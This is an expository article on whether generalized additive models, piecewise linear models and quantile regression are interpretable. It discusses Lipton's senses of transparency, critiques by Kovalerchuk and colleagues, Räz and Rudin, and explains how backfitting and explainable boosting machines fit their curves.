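# Generalized additive models, piecewise linear surrogates and quantile regression as interpretable models: what their transparency establishes

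## What is claimed when a model is called interpretable

In statistics and machine learning, an interpretable model is one whose predictions a person can follow and explain. Interpretability matters most in fields such as lending, insurance and medicine, where a prediction can lead to someone being denied a loan or a treatment and where the law often requires reasons. Analysts in these fields have long preferred models with simple parts, on the assumption that a person can then understand the whole model. Generalized additive models, piecewise linear models and quantile regressions all have a reputation for being interpretable in this way, and all are related to the ordinary linear model.

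### The linear model and three of its relatives

Training a model means using past cases, with known inputs and known outcomes, to settle on a rule for new cases. Once training stops the rule is fixed, and the same inputs always give the same output. This fixed rule is the prediction function, f. In a linear model it is a weighted sum:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs for one case, and b is a constant. Each coefficient w is the amount the sum changes when its input increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed.

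If the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a borrower defaults, the sum cannot serve as a probability, because nothing keeps it between 0 and 1. A link function connects the two scales. The usual choice treats the sum s as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Take an invented lender whose model is

s = −2 + 0.04 × (debt ratio in percent) + 0.5 × (late payments)

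A borrower with a debt ratio of 30 and two late payments has a log-odds sum of 0.2, which is a 55 percent chance of default. A third late payment raises that to 67 percent. A borrower with a debt ratio of 10 and no late payments has a 17 percent chance, which a first late payment raises to 25 percent. The late-payment coefficient is 0.5 in both cases, but it adds 12 percentage points for the first borrower and 8 for the second. Even in a model this simple, readers need to know which scale a coefficient is on to interpret it correctly.

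A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each straight-line term in a linear model with a curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write it as g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where g is the link function and each fᵢ is a shape function, the curve for one input. The height of a curve at a borrower's value is that input's contribution to the sum. A first late payment might matter a great deal and a seventh hardly at all, which a single coefficient cannot express. In the basic form, the curve for late payments is the same whatever the debt ratio, so some versions add terms for pairs of inputs.

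The graph of a piecewise linear model with one input is usually a chain of straight segments that meet at points called knots. For example, the debt ratio might add nothing to the output up to 20 percent and 0.06 per percentage point after that. With several inputs, the model divides the possible cases into regions and uses one linear formula in each. It can be read like any linear model within a region, but the coefficients change from one region to the next.

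Ordinary regression predicts the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, whereas quantile regression predicts the value below which a chosen share of those outcomes, called the quantile level τ, falls. With τ = 0.9, a model of delivery times estimates the time within which nine in ten parcels with the same inputs will arrive. Each level has its own coefficients, and an analyst can fit several levels to get a rough picture of the whole spread of outcomes.

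### Three senses of transparency

People routinely call such models interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that this gives the claims a "quasi-scientific character", and distinguished three things a transparent model might offer.

A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person could do this by hand for the lender's model above, but not for a linear model with ten thousand inputs, although its formula has the same form. This is why Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by type, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model can also be large even though each prediction takes little work. A full decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep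 has 1,024 end points, yet a person reaches any one of them in ten steps. Similarly, a person can read one value off each of a GAM's thirty curves and add them up, which is tedious but doable, but probably can't keep all thirty curves in mind at once.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning on its own. A loan officer can interpret a coefficient on "late payments" but not one on an engineered score that blends forty ratios. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need such engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which makes them less decomposable.

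Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, and Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. This is an advantage, but it is of little use to a rejected borrower, because a person can know how the procedure converges without knowing the coefficients it produced.

Later writers kept Lipton's three labels but changed their meanings. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, since a person could work through a tiny neural network by hand even if its training lacked any guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets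 and sorted them by their main kind of transparency. It classed linear models and GAMs as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable. It used "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open path from input to output, which is not Lipton's sense of the term.

Billa and colleagues measured accuracy and training time but not interpretability, because the field has no accepted metric for it. Their label for GAMs is therefore a judgment about the form of the model, which they did not test on readers. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes GAMs as highly interpretable if they are simple enough, which usually means they have few smooth curves.

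### Understanding a model and understanding the world

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding of a model from understanding with a model. Understanding of a model means grasping how its prediction function behaves, and it comes in degrees. A person shows it by saying what happens to the output when an input changes, or by anticipating the general shape of the behaviour without doing the calculations. Understanding with a model means using it to learn about whatever produced the data.

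A person can understand a model correctly and still be wrong to act on it, as shown by a well-known medical case that Lipton takes from 2015 work by Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data, since these patients did die less often, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A visible coefficient is useful because it gives a doctor something to object to, but the objection depends on clinical knowledge that the doctor can't get from the model.

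A feature's coefficient also depends on which other features are in the model. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton's earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, gives a similar example with diabetes. When blood glucose is among the inputs, the positive weight one would expect on sugar intake shifts to glucose, which predicts the disease much better.

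Räz accepts the fragility but treats it as a problem for understanding with the model, that is, for using the model to learn about the world. This seems right, since it can be perfectly clear what each of two flu models computes even when their coefficients have opposite signs. But that clarity is little help to someone who looked at the coefficient to learn about vaccination, and Räz grants that understanding with a model seems to be the primary concern. The defence of studying the model by itself is that this has to come first, because nobody can judge how a model's behaviour relates to the world without knowing what the behaviour is.

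### The whole model and the single decision

A global account describes how the prediction function behaves over all inputs. A local account explains one prediction, or a small group of similar ones. In a linear model, both come from the same coefficients. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, take the coefficients as the global account and each coefficient times the case's value as the local one. For the invented borrower with a debt ratio of 30 and two late payments, debt adds 1.2 to the sum and late payments add 1.0. Debt adds more for this borrower even though its coefficient, which is in different units, is less than a tenth the size.

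The two accounts fit together because of a property that Räz singles out. In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. GAMs lack this property. The effect of one more late payment depends on how many there were already, though not on the borrower's other inputs, at least on the scale on which the terms are added. In a piecewise linear model, knowing how the function behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves within that region, but not beyond it.

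Seeing every part of a model does not answer every question about a single decision. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that some natural questions about the predictions of GAMs, which are commonly viewed as interpretable, are computationally hard to answer.

A model's owner can also give a true local explanation while keeping the global one secret. Lenders, for example, may have to justify each refusal but not want competitors to copy their model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to do both for rule-based models. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income under 5,000 dollars, and a 19-year-old with an income of 4,000 applies. Quoting the rule would reveal that everyone with an income under 5,000 is refused. The lender can instead give the reason "income under 5,000 and age 20 or less".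 This is faithful on the paper's definition because it contains every condition of the actual rule, so anyone else who fits it would also be refused.

On three credit datasets, these explanations never covered an applicant whom the model would have accepted. Explanations from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple approximation around a single case, had false positive rates of about 3 to 20 percent. But the 19-year-old may well believe that age counted against them, although the rule does not mention age. Zhong and colleagues reply, in effect, that the lender could split the rule into one for younger and one for older applicants without changing any decision, and then quote the half that applies. That is formally sound, but the applicant still learns a set of conditions sufficient for refusal without learning which of them led to it.

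"Transparent" here means open to outsiders, whereas Lipton used it for a model whose mechanism people can understand. A model with a million coefficients can be published without anyone understanding it. A lender can also keep a list of rules secret and still use it to give each applicant a correct reason. The distinction also matters for additive models. According to Zhong and colleagues, sparse GAMs with step-shaped curves are the most common models in financial risk scoring, and a lender can convert them into rules.

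### How the claim reached regulated industries

Hastie and Tibshirani, who invented GAMs in the 1980s, wrote in 1990 that an analyst can plot the fitted curves separately to examine the role of each input. Räz traces the models' interpretability to this. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, a practical guide by Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), makes a broader claim that covers several kinds of model. One part addresses analysts in banking and insurance who cannot use machine learning for their predictions because they must be able to explain them. As alternatives to ordinary regression, it offers GAMs, quantile regression (presented as a traditional linear model for different percentiles) and penalized regression, which shrinks or drops coefficients. It calls them "trusted linear models, but used in new and different ways". A separate passage suggests trying piecewise linear models when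 machine learning vastly outperforms a linear model.

The guide says linear models earned trust because each input pushes the prediction in only one direction, at a rate given by its coefficient, so a lender can automatically generate reasons for a refusal. It therefore ranks linear functions that move in a single direction as the easiest to interpret and curved functions that can rise and fall as the hardest. Curved functions that move in a single direction rank between them but remain highly interpretable.

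GAMs fit awkwardly into that ranking. A curve in a GAM can rise and then fall, so unless the analyst constrains it, the model can land in the hardest class. Hall and colleagues partly concede this. They write that GAMs can produce "quite complex nonlinear functions", describe them as a way to trade interpretability for accuracy by hand, and suggest that an analyst whose regulator dislikes a fitted curve might replace it with a logarithm or some other simple function. A GAM keeps the linear model's additive form, so each input can still be read separately, but it does not guarantee the constant rate and single direction that made the automatic reasons possible.

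According to the guide, piecewise models could provide local interpretability, but potentially at the expense of global interpretability, and adding many pieces makes the function extremely complex. "Local" here covers groups, such as a cluster of similar customers, as well as single predictions. A bank with one linear formula for each of five customer groups could explain a decision to any customer with a short list of coefficients. To describe its whole lending policy, it would need all five lists and the boundaries between the groups.

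## The argument that simplicity is not interpretability

The guide by Hall, Ambati and Phan assumed that people can interpret linear models because the models are simple. Boris Kovalerchuk, a computer scientist at Central Washington University, has criticized that assumption with two sets of co-authors. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) wrote that it is generally incorrect to list linear regression among interpretable models. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) developed the criticism in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* and directed much of it at the guide.

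Huber and colleagues take the usual claim that linear models are interpretable to mean that anyone can compute a model's output from its inputs. They argue that the purpose of interpreting a model is to convince its user, such as a doctor, that it is good enough to use, and that being able to do the arithmetic does not achieve this. A model that relies on a spurious pattern can be just as simple as one that relies on the attributes that matter. The weights (their word for coefficients) do not provide this assurance either, because they change with the units of measurement, become ambiguous when inputs are correlated, combine quantities that have no meaningful sum, and may be too numerous to keep in mind. They conclude that linear models are not unconditionally interpretable, but allow that one can be interpretable when all its inputs measure the same property, such as temperature at successive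 moments.

This conclusion is not very controversial. Lipton had already denied that linear models are interpretable just because they are linear, and the 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* accepts that correlated inputs, model size and obscure features limit how well people can interpret them. Unqualified claims still appear, though. *NIMO* (2025), which presents a model that adds neural-network corrections to linear coefficients, describes such coefficients as "inherently interpretable feature effects". The more useful question is how much each of the four objections weakens the case for calling simple models interpretable.

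### "Explained", "explainable" and "quasi-explanation"

Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model explained when an expert in the field accepts it as accurate enough and consistent with knowledge from outside the dataset. A model is merely explainable when the expert understands it and can apply it to new cases but does not yet see it as consistent with that knowledge. They compare this to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which matched the observations before anyone had a theory of why. A quasi-explanation uses terms foreign to the field, such as distances, weights or hidden layers, which may satisfy a data scientist but mean little to a radiologist.

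Under these definitions, an explanation must be acceptable to the expert. The pneumonia model therefore doesn't count as explained, because doctors would rightly reject it, however clearly they could see how it used asthma in its predictions. Räz would count the same model as well understood and treat its poor guidance on treatment as a separate matter. A linear model can therefore meet Räz's standard without meeting the one set by Kovalerchuk and colleagues.

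### Weights and units of measurement

Huber and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer whenever

0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape measure) + 0.5 × (percent growth since the last test) > 10

Growth seems to matter more than size because it has a larger weight, but this depends on the units. If the hospital records size in square centimetres, the weight for size has to be 30 instead of 0.3, and size seems to matter sixty times as much as growth, even though every diagnosis stays the same. Kovalerchuk and colleagues made the same point in 2020 with an object's length and weight, where switching from decimetres to metres changed which looked more important.

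Suppose a tumour measures 200 mm² and has grown by 20 percent. Size contributes 0.3 × 200 = 60 to the sum, or 30 × 2 = 60 if the hospital uses square centimetres. Growth contributes 10 in both cases. The objection is therefore a good reason never to rank inputs by their raw weights, but it doesn't affect the contributions, and for this patient size contributes much more than growth. The weights are also still readable with their units, since 0.3 per square millimetre and 30 per square centimetre are the same rate.

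Contributions can still change with the unit of measurement when units have different zero points. Huber and colleagues also give the example of the sum 5 × (blood pressure) + 3 × (body temperature) + 7 × (body mass index). At 37 degrees Celsius, temperature contributes 111. In Fahrenheit, the weight becomes 1.67 and the contribution 164, so the model needs a constant of −53 to keep the sum the same. On either scale, however, a fever of 39 degrees Celsius adds 6 to the sum compared with a normal temperature of 37. It is therefore safest to report the difference in contribution between a patient and a reference patient.

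Analysts often standardize the inputs to make weights comparable, so that each weight gives the effect of one standard deviation. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, a later restatement of the critique, object that users can then no longer read the effect of a real unit from the weight. The ranking of inputs also depends on who is in the data. Suppose a rule has weights of 0.3 per mm² of tumour size and 0.5 per percentage point of growth. Size has a standard deviation of 100 mm² at one hospital and 10 mm² at another, while growth has one of 20 percentage points at both. An increase of one standard deviation in size then adds 30 to the result at the first hospital and 3 at the second, compared with 10 for growth at both. Size therefore ranks above growth at the first hospital and below it at the second, although the rule is the same.

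Salih and Wang claim that linear models cannot explain individual decisions. They argue that a rejected mortgage applicant could not find out what weakened the application, because a coefficient is an average effect over the whole sample. This misunderstands what the model computes, since the coefficient times the applicant's value is exactly what that input added to the model's output. The applicant can't tell from this whether the average effect holds for people like them, but that is a question about the world rather than about the model's computation.

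### Correlated inputs

Looking at contributions does not help when inputs are correlated. Suppose the invented lender gets the debt ratio from two credit bureaus whose figures are almost always the same. The model could put a weight of 0.04 on the first figure and none on the second, or 0.02 on each, or 0.54 on the first and −0.50 on the second. For a borrower with a ratio of 30 in both files, all three models give a total of 1.2, but the separate contributions are 1.2 and 0 in the first, 0.6 and 0.6 in the second, and 16.2 and −15 in the third. The lender has almost no reason, based on past data, to prefer one model over the others.

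Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, examined how far this goes in real data. For an ordinary linear regression, the part of a weight's variance that comes from noise in the outcome is

Var(w) = (σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − R²)

Here σ² is the variance left in the outcome once the inputs are known, N is the number of cases, and R² measures how well the other inputs predict this one. An R² of 0.99 makes the last factor 100 and the typical error in the weight ten times what it would be without correlation. Statisticians often treat a factor above 10 as severe. In a dataset on superconductors, Sharma and colleagues found a factor of around 10,000 for one summary of atomic radius, yet that input had one of the largest weights in the model.

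The superconductor model predicts the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance, using 81 features of its chemical composition. Sharma and colleagues fitted it to 500 random samples of 810 materials each, and the weights often varied between samples by at least their average size. The weights became stable when the samples were twenty times larger, and the model did almost equally well on training data and new data (an R² of 0.738 and 0.735). But the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass still had weights with opposite signs, although the two features are strongly correlated and both are related to the outcome in the same direction. A physicist who read the weights as physical effects would conclude that two versions of the same quantity have opposite effects.

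A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. It removed most of these reversals, but Sharma and colleagues warn that changing the strength of the penalty can drastically change the pattern of weights while hardly changing the predictions. The lasso, another penalty, sets some weights to zero, which leaves a shorter model. Huber and colleagues point out that without causal knowledge, an analyst using the lasso may discard a cause and keep a variable that merely depends on it. The critics are therefore right about correlation, though as with the two flu models, what it damages is the reader's ability to learn about the world.

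### Sums of unlike quantities

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also object that a weighted sum of unlike quantities has no meaning in the field those quantities come from. Doctors have no concept of blood pressure plus temperature. Even systolic plus diastolic pressure is doubtful, since one describes the heart while it pumps and the other while it rests. Huber and colleagues add that three apples and four oranges make seven only once someone has introduced the idea of fruit, and that nobody has introduced a similar idea for blood pressure and temperature.

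In many linear models, the weights convert unlike quantities into a common unit. In a model of house prices, one weight is in dollars per square metre and another in dollars per bathroom, so the terms the model adds are all in dollars. In the lender's model they are all in log-odds. The tumour rule is easier to criticise because its sum is only a score to compare with 10, not a probability, a cost or any other named quantity. Log-odds fall in between, since they have an exact meaning but not one that most doctors use. Medicine has also adopted formulas that combine unlike quantities. Body mass index, which Huber and colleagues use as an ordinary input, is weight divided by the square of height.

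Huber and colleagues ask how many doctors would make life-critical decisions on the basis of such sums, but they offer no evidence about what doctors do. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives anecdotes that point the other way. Her *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, whose biostatistician friends reported that "Doctors can interpret logistic regression", a linear model on the log-odds scale. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who saw the logistic models made comments that helped the team find problems in the data. The engineers, at least, could use a weighted sum of very different things.

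### How many variables a person can follow

Huber and colleagues mention human limits only briefly, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on how few items people can process at once. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, give a fuller version under the heading "Not All Linear Models are Interpretable". They start with a model of the size of car insurance claims:

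log(expected claim) = b₀ + b₁ × (driver's age) + b₂ × (vehicle's age) + b₃ × (1 if male)

In a linear model with driver's age, vehicle's age and sex as inputs, one more year of driver's age adds b₁ to the sum for everyone. If the model also includes the square of vehicle's age, a term for driver's age times vehicle's age, and another for driver's age times sex, an extra year adds b₁, plus a coefficient times the vehicle's age, plus a further coefficient if the driver is male. The model still has only three inputs and is still linear in its coefficients, but no single coefficient gives the effect of driver's age.

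Professional reviewers also struggle, according to a 2017 survey cited by Kuo and Lupton. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, asked regulators about reviewing generalized linear models (linear models with a link function) and other predictive models. They most often answered that complex filings, or a lack of resources or expertise, made this difficult. Kuo and Lupton suggest that actuaries, regulators and the public should agree on the questions that explanations of a pricing model must answer, and then call the model interpretable if its explanations answer them.

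Size is a problem for every kind of model, so it gives no reason to single out linear ones. Räz treats the problem as a matter of degree, with interpretability generally falling as inputs are added. Kovalerchuk and colleagues themselves endorse a definition that would let experiments settle the question. It defines a model's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. A weighted sum of three inputs might do fairly well on such a test.

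### Replacing a line with rules

The critics propose converting a linear model into logical rules. With two inputs, the boundary between two classes is a straight line, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues approximate with a staircase. Each step becomes a rule such as "if the length is between 2 and 3 metres and the weight is between 10 and 40 kilograms, the object is in class 1". The rule contains no weights, and its limits are in real units. Kovalerchuk and colleagues concede that the set of rules "can be quite large", but argue that a user needs to see only the one that applies to the case at hand.

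If cases are spread evenly over a square and the boundary is its diagonal, a staircase of k equal steps that crosses the diagonal at the middle of each step puts 1/(4k) of the cases on the wrong side. Ten steps misplace 2.5 percent of the cases, and reducing that to 0.25 percent takes a hundred steps. The number of steps grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With nine inputs and ten intervals for each, a regular staircase needs a hundred million steps.

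Real data fill only a small part of that space, so far fewer rules can be enough. Huber and colleagues tested this with hyperblocks, which are boxes with a minimum and a maximum for each input. On a breast cancer dataset with nine inputs and 683 cases, their linear rule was right 98.1 percent of the time, and replacing it took 26 hyperblocks, 13 of which contained a single case. On a radar dataset with 34 inputs, replacing the linear rule took 45 hyperblocks. Of these, 27 contained a single case, always one that the linear rule had got wrong. A box around one known case records that case but is little help in classifying new cases. Huber and colleagues described a large number of single-case blocks as undesirable and wrote that this did not happen in their experiments, but such blocks made up at least half of the total on both datasets.

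| | Breast cancer data | Radar data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9 | 34 |
| Numbers in the linear rule (weights and threshold) | 10 | 35 |
| Hyperblocks | 26 | 45 |
| Hyperblocks with more than one case | 13 | 18 |
| Limits in those hyperblocks, at most | 234 | 1,224 |

The full set of rules is therefore much longer than the formula it replaces. The defence that a user needs only one rule works fairly well for the breast cancer data, where a rule has at most nine ranges. For the radar data, a single rule can have 34 ranges, or 68 limits. Kovalerchuk and colleagues wrote that it is hard to imagine anyone meaningfully tracing a decision tree branch with 50 conditions, and by that standard their own rules for the radar data can also be too long.

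Judging which input matters more also depends on units. Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider a step that is 10 metres long and 50 kilograms high. If an expert regards 2 metres and 5 kilograms as the smallest differences that matter, the step spans 5 units of length and 10 of weight. If the expert chooses 25 kilograms instead, it spans 5 and 2, which reverses the conclusion. They accept that an expert has to set these units, a choice much like deciding how to standardize weights.

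A linear rule gives an answer for every possible case, but a new case may fall outside all the blocks. Snyder and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, simplify the blocks and handle the uncovered cases with a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a case by the known cases closest to it. That method needs a measure of distance, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues had listed distance in 2020 among the terms foreign to the user's field. Rules in real units help someone who wants a reason for one decision based on a few inputs, but the critics' objections to linear models also apply to them.

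### The extension to related models

Huber and colleagues extend their critique to GAMs, piecewise linear models and quantile regression in a few sentences, without an example or an experiment. They argue that the guide by Hall and colleagues equates the interpretability of GAMs with simplicity, so everything Huber and colleagues have written about simplicity applies to GAMs too. They assert that piecewise linear functions have the same problems as GAMs, and that each model in a set of quantile regressions has the same problems as a linear model. They describe quantile regressions as linear models for different subsets of the training data. This is inaccurate, because the fit at every quantile level uses all the data.

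It follows that simplicity alone makes none of these models interpretable, but not that all four objections apply to each model with equal force. For example, a change of units only relabels the horizontal axis of a GAM's curve, while correlated inputs can cause problems for all three kinds of model.

### Other accounts of simplicity

Räz also denies that interpretability is the same as simplicity, but reaches a different conclusion about linear models. Räz compares them with small decision trees, which most researchers consider just as interpretable, and finds that people understand the two differently. People understand a linear model through the form of its function, which lets them consider each input's contribution separately and then add the contributions up. They understand a tree by looking at how its questions divide the cases into groups, and then at the prediction for each group.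 A tree's function is generally not linear, and it jumps from one value to another. The only functions that both kinds of model can express are constants, which give everyone the same prediction. So no useful mathematical property is shared by everything that people find interpretable.

Räz names four things that affect interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved the effect of a single input can be, and how complicated the interactions between inputs are. These do not combine into a single score. Even a fairly small tree can involve interactions between several inputs that would be hard to read in a formula, but a person can follow them in the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions. If Räz is right, the critics who prefer rules are choosing one of two good ways to grasp a model, and their preference does not show that the other way fails.

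Rudin defends simplicity, but with a broader idea of what counts as simple. Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that Breiman was thinking of linear models and of trees that the software of the time could not optimize. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and this includes GAMs and optimized decision trees. Linear models can be too simple, because if age is an input, the score has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk that someone will reoffend, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a GAM can express.

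Rudin argues that when outcomes are noisy, as they usually are in lending or medicine, models that are simple in this broader sense tend to predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin also denies that an interpretable model has to describe causes. Past crimes help predict future crimes without causing them, and a model that uses them can still be interpretable. This separates interpretability from much of what Kovalerchuk and colleagues require of an "explained" model. But fitting a model on an index card limits its length, and Rudin, who argues mostly about accuracy, leaves open how well people understand what is on the card.

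An older experiment supports Rudin's point about straight lines. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, took the real records of 14,407 people in a US health survey, with 79 features each, and replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones. The simulated risk of death depended only on age and body mass index (BMI), both on rescaled axes, and its log-odds were

1.265 × age + 0.0233 + (1 − p) × (0.388 × BMI − 0.325) + p × (1.714 × BMI² − 1)

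The effect of BMI is a straight line when p is 0 and U-shaped when p is 1, so that very thin and very heavy people are both at higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues raised p in steps of 0.1 and at each step fitted a linear logistic regression with a lasso penalty and a set of boosted decision trees, a model that adds up many small trees. As the curve became stronger, the linear model put increasing weight on features that had no effect on the simulated outcome. These features were related to age and BMI in nonlinear ways, so the model could use them to approximate the curve it could not fit directly, which made it slightly more accurate. The boosted trees used only age and BMI throughout.

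According to *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025), an input's ordinary regression coefficient in such a situation is a weighted average of the slopes of the true curve, provided the input's relationships with the other inputs are linear. For a U-shaped effect, the falling and rising parts can cancel out, so an input that matters a great deal may have a coefficient near zero. If the input's relationships with the other inputs are nonlinear, as they were in the health survey, the coefficient is also biased away from that average.

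Lundberg and colleagues call the result a drop in interpretability. In Räz's terms it is a loss of understanding with the model, since the coefficients still correctly described how the linear model used the irrelevant features. The result is not evidence against additive models in general, because the simulated log-odds were the sum of a straight line for age and a curve for BMI, which is the form of a GAM.

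## How an additive model works and what its curves state

In compact notation, the formula for a GAM is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the model's expected outcome for a case, g is again the link function, and β₀ is a constant, the intercept. Σ adds up the contributions from the shape functions fⱼ, one per input. Analysts can use straight lines for some inputs and curves for others.

Giving each input its own curve makes the model easier to read, but *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) describes its main motivation as statistical. A flexible model estimates the outcome for a case by averaging over similar cases, and when there are many inputs, hardly any cases are similar in all of them. If cases are spread evenly over a single input, an interval that contains a tenth of them covers a tenth of the input's range. With ten inputs, a box that contains a tenth of the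 cases has to cover 79 percent of the range of every input, so the cases inside it are not very similar.

### Backfitting

The right curve for one input depends on the curves for the others, so the curves can't be fitted independently. Backfitting, the method Hastie and Tibshirani used, estimates one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the inputs repeatedly.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands of dollars, from floor area, distance to the city centre and the age of the building. Backfitting starts with the average price, say 300, as the intercept, and with all three curves flat at zero. A few rounds later, a house that sold for 360 might have a contribution of 25 for distance and −5 for age. This leaves 360 − 300 − 25 + 5 = 40 for floor area to explain, which is the house's partial residual for floor area. Backfitting calculates this residual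 for every house and fits a smooth curve of the residuals against floor area, which becomes the new floor-area curve. It then does the same for distance, using the new floor-area curve, and then for age. It stops when another round hardly changes the fit.

Many methods can draw the smooth curve. Hastie and Tibshirani mostly fitted short straight lines to neighbouring cases, but they noted that splines would work as well or better at a higher computational cost. A smoothing spline is the curve f that minimizes

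Σ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

where rᵢ is the partial residual of case i. The first part penalizes distance from the points and the second penalizes bending. With λ at zero, the curve passes through every point (if no two cases share the same input value), and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line.

Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani replace each outcome y with a working value, s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), where s is the case's current sum and p its current probability. They then run backfitting on these values, giving each case a weight of p(1 − p), and repeat the process with the updated sums. For a borrower with a sum of −2, and so a 12 percent chance of default, the working value is 6.4 after a default and −3.1 after repayment. If 12 percent of such borrowers default, their working values average −2, which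 equals their current sum, so these cases give no reason to change the curves.

One of the 1986 examples uses data on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer. The model uses a patient's age, year of operation and number of lymph nodes with cancer to predict whether the patient survived at least five years. It explained 13 percent of the deviance, a counterpart of variance for yes-or-no outcomes, when fitted with curves and 7 percent with straight lines. The curves closely resembled a formula other statisticians had built by hand for the same data, which included a cubic in age and the logarithm of the number of nodes. The three curves show exactly what the model does, although the model leaves most of the variation in survival unexplained.

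### Boosting with small trees

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, has the same formula but builds its curves from decision trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The software first sorts each input's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases and sets every curve to zero. It then grows a very small tree on the first input to divide its bins into two or three groups, and calculates the average residual in each group. It multiplies these averages by a low learning rate and adds the results to that input's curve. It then updates the residuals and repeats these steps for the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times.

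The residual here is what remains after subtracting all the curves, including the one that the software is about to change. If the floor-area curve is at 30 for the house above, the residual is 10, whereas the partial residual was 40. Backfitting would redraw the whole floor-area curve from the partial residuals, but boosting makes a small correction to it. If houses larger than 120 square metres have an average residual of 8 and the learning rate is 0.04, the curve rises by 0.32, or 320 dollars, for houses larger than that.

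Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees for floor area add up to a single step-shaped curve. The software can then discard the trees and keep a table with one height per bin. To make a prediction, it looks up one height for each input, adds them to the intercept and applies the inverse link function.

The learning rate is low so that the model can divide an effect among inputs that carry similar information. At a higher rate, the first input could remove most of the residual in one step and leave little for the others. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the software of that name, states that the order of the inputs does not matter when the algorithm cycles through them at a very low rate. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation for the current version, explains that since February 2024 the default settings have mixed these rounds with greedy steps,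 which favour the inputs that improve the fit most. It warns that this may change the curves, so two analysts with the same data can get different curves from different versions of the software.

### Why the curves are centred

The formula alone does not fix the height of each curve, because an analyst could raise the floor-area curve by 50 everywhere and lower the distance curve by 50 without changing any prediction. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard convention of shifting each curve until its average over the training cases is zero and letting the intercept absorb the difference. In a model without a link function, the intercept is then the average outcome.

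With a logistic link, the intercept is the average sum, but converting it to a probability does not give the average probability. If half of a lender's borrowers have a sum of −4 and the other half have a sum of 0, the average sum is −2, which converts to a 12 percent chance of default. The average chance of default is actually 26 percent, because the first half have a 2 percent chance and the second half have a 50 percent chance.

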